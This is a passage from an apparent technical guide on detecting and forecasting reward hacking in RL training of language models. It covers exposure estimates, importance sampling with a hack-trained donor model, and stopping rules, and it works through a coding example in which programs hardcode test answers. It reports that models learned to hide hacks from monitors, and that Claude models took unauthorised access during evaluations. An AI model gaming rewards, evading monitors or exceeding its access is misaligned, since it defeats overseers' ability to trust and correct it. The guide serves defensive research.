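The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges in 36 main runs, and hacking took hold in 12. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2. A judge's overall accuracy also predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3 per cent accuracy in only one.

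Hacking took hold only on problems that the policy rarely solved. In a group of eight responses, GRPO gives each accepted one an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems, which gives an advantage of nearly 2. On easy problems they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was between 0.7 and 0.8. Developers should therefore sample from the hardest problems in the planned run as well as the typical ones.

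This is good evidence for the method but not yet for its use on large models. The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them through fine-tuning. They also knew in advance what to look for, whereas a developer has to recognise new hacks by reading responses. A later hack can also replace the first one to spread. This happened in three runs from a follow-up experiment, even though the second pattern's exposure before training had been lower than that of any pattern that spread first.

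Exposure is more useful for ranking hacks within one planned run than for comparing different models. *SimHack* found that a policy with a higher initial hack rate could take longer to reach the point where hacking dominates. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), based partly on the company's experience with RL in many domains, likewise attributes hacking to training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards.

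Sampling takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses to measure each policy on each set of problems, about 5 per cent of the number in one training run, so most of the effort goes into reading the responses. A pass means that the common, high-scoring responses look honest at the start of RL. The test doesn't cover behaviour that first appears during RL.

In the example, the developers sample 100 programs for each of 1,000 problems from the planned run and read the top-scoring program for each problem. A few of these programs only list the answers to the worked examples in the problem statement, and those examples are also among the graded tests. An automatic search finds 40 such programs among all 100,000, and 24 of them score above the average for their problem. The exposure, counting only those 24, is 256 × 0.00024, or about 0.06 per step. That is about 92 rewarded hacks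 over the whole run, even if they never become more common. The developers consider this minor and leave the reward unchanged.

### Step 5: Estimate the rate of rare hacks

Plain sampling needs very many responses to make the $3/N$ limit very low. Importance sampling is meant to need fewer, by producing hacks on purpose and then correcting for how unlikely the model was to produce them unprompted.

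EleutherAI applied it to programming problems with deliberate loopholes, using GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked programs with no reasoning attached. When this copy, the donor, was then allowed to reason before answering, it often wrote about exploiting the loophole. The researchers took the first few words of its reasoning, gave them to the original model as the start of its own, and let the original model finish. The estimated hack rate is

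$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

where $z_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The original model's probability of writing that opening is $p(z_i)$, and the donor's is $q(z_i)$.

Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts, the original model writes it once in 100,000, and half of the continuations are hacks. Sampling from the donor then produces a hack that starts this way about once in 200 attempts. Each one counts as a thousandth of a hack because the original model writes the opening a thousand times less often, which gives the correct rate of one in 200,000. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 200,000 responses to find one.

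The estimate is right on average only if the donor can write every opening that leads the original model to hack, and it is very noisy if the donor rarely writes the most likely ones. EleutherAI checked the estimate by fine-tuning the original model on other kinds of hack and measuring the real hack rate as it rose.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
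| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first checkpoint, the method predicted one hack in about 300 million responses, but the real rate was about one in 3,400. Some later estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a rate and shows how noisy the weights are.

The early estimates were low because the method targeted deliberate hacks, while most hacks at that stage were accidental. The donor's openings discuss exploiting the problem, but 62.5 per cent of the hacks at checkpoint 15 contained no such language. In those cases, the model had not reasoned about exploiting the loophole but happened to write a program that did so.

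The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints ranked all six cases in which a hack later became common above all ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on hacks from models trained on ordinary data. The experiment also used fine-tuning instead of RL, and the prompts contained hints about the loopholes.

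For now, a low estimate from this method shouldn't count as a pass, but a rising estimate is a reason for concern. The method takes a moderate amount of compute, mainly to fine-tune a copy of the target and generate several thousand responses. Developers also need examples of the hack to train the donor, so the method can't reveal a hack that nobody has thought of.

In the example, the developers want to know whether the 7B model might still reach the test files. None of the 100,000 programs sampled earlier did. Since the measure catches 90 per cent of hacks, the upper limit on the hack rate is about 0.000033, or 13 hacks in 384,000 programs, provided that the samples are independent and the rate doesn't grow. Importance sampling gives a much lower estimate of 0.00000002, but if it were as far off as EleutherAI's worst estimates, the true rate could be about 0.002. The developers therefore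 keep the limit from plain sampling and plan to repeat the importance-sampling estimate during training to see whether it rises.

### Step 6: Start the large run and set stopping rules

The last step is to train the target briefly on the real reward and compare its policy shift with the proxy's on the same text. If the shifts are similar, the proxy trials are more relevant to the target. If they disagree, developers can look at the programs where they differ most. This use of the comparison is inferred from the work of Fu and colleagues, who measured the correlation between such shifts to explain transfer. Nobody seems to have tested whether it warns of reward hacking.

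Two short runs of the target with different seeds are better than one, because noise alone lowers the correlation. The comparison should also treat suspicious programs separately, because they are so rare that the proxy and the target could disagree completely about them with little effect on the overall correlation.

Stopping rules have more published support. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the score for how well a model understood known hacks rose about 40 steps before the hack rate did. A higher score predicted more hacking later, even at checkpoints where the model still hacked rarely. When the score was below 0.1, later hack rates stayed close to their minimum. Checking the score every 20 steps in a similar environment could give some warning, but only of hacks the developers already know about.

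The measure used to decide when to stop a run should not be part of the reward. *SimHack* cites earlier evidence that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide their hacks from it. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during the runs in which the model learned to hack, but there were too few of these runs to be sure of the cause.

A clean short run doesn't rule out problems later in training. Some models began to exploit their reward only in the second half, so the stopping rules need to stay in force for the whole run.

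Anthropic's experience suggests that audits of a finished large model can miss serious problems, so a clean trial on a smaller model deserves even less trust. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took unauthorised actions online during security evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a security exercise with no legitimate solution, and renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

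In the example, the developers write their rules before the run starts. They will stop if more than 0.5 per cent of programs are hacks in two checks in a row, or if the training reward rises for 100 steps without improvement on the hidden tests. They then train the 7B model for 100 steps with each of two seeds, at about 13 per cent of the planned run's cost.

The policy shifts of the two 7B runs correlate at 0.70 with each other and at about 0.55 with the 3B proxy's. For programs that list the worked examples' answers, however, the average shift is positive in both 7B runs and slightly negative in the proxy. The share of such programs has risen from 0.04 to 0.2 per cent. This is below the stopping threshold, but if the share keeps growing fivefold every 100 steps, it will reach 1 per cent by step 200.

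### The decision in the example

The developers let their colleagues keep using the repaired reward on proxies of up to 3B, with the hidden tests as a check. They also approve the 7B model that received the 3B proxy's policy shift. This model passed the transfer threshold, and when they sample it separately, it lists the example answers no more often than it did before the transfer.

They refuse to approve the 1,500-step run or to accept the claim that hacks would stay below 1 per cent. They also refuse to let another team use the small trials to justify training a 32B model on this reward, because results from the short 7B runs already contradict those from the 3B runs.

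The obvious fix is to remove the worked examples from the graded tests. That changes the reward, so the earlier results no longer certify it. The developers repeat the 3B runs to check that the 3B models still learn from the new reward. They then rescore the saved 7B samples and read the programs that now score highest.
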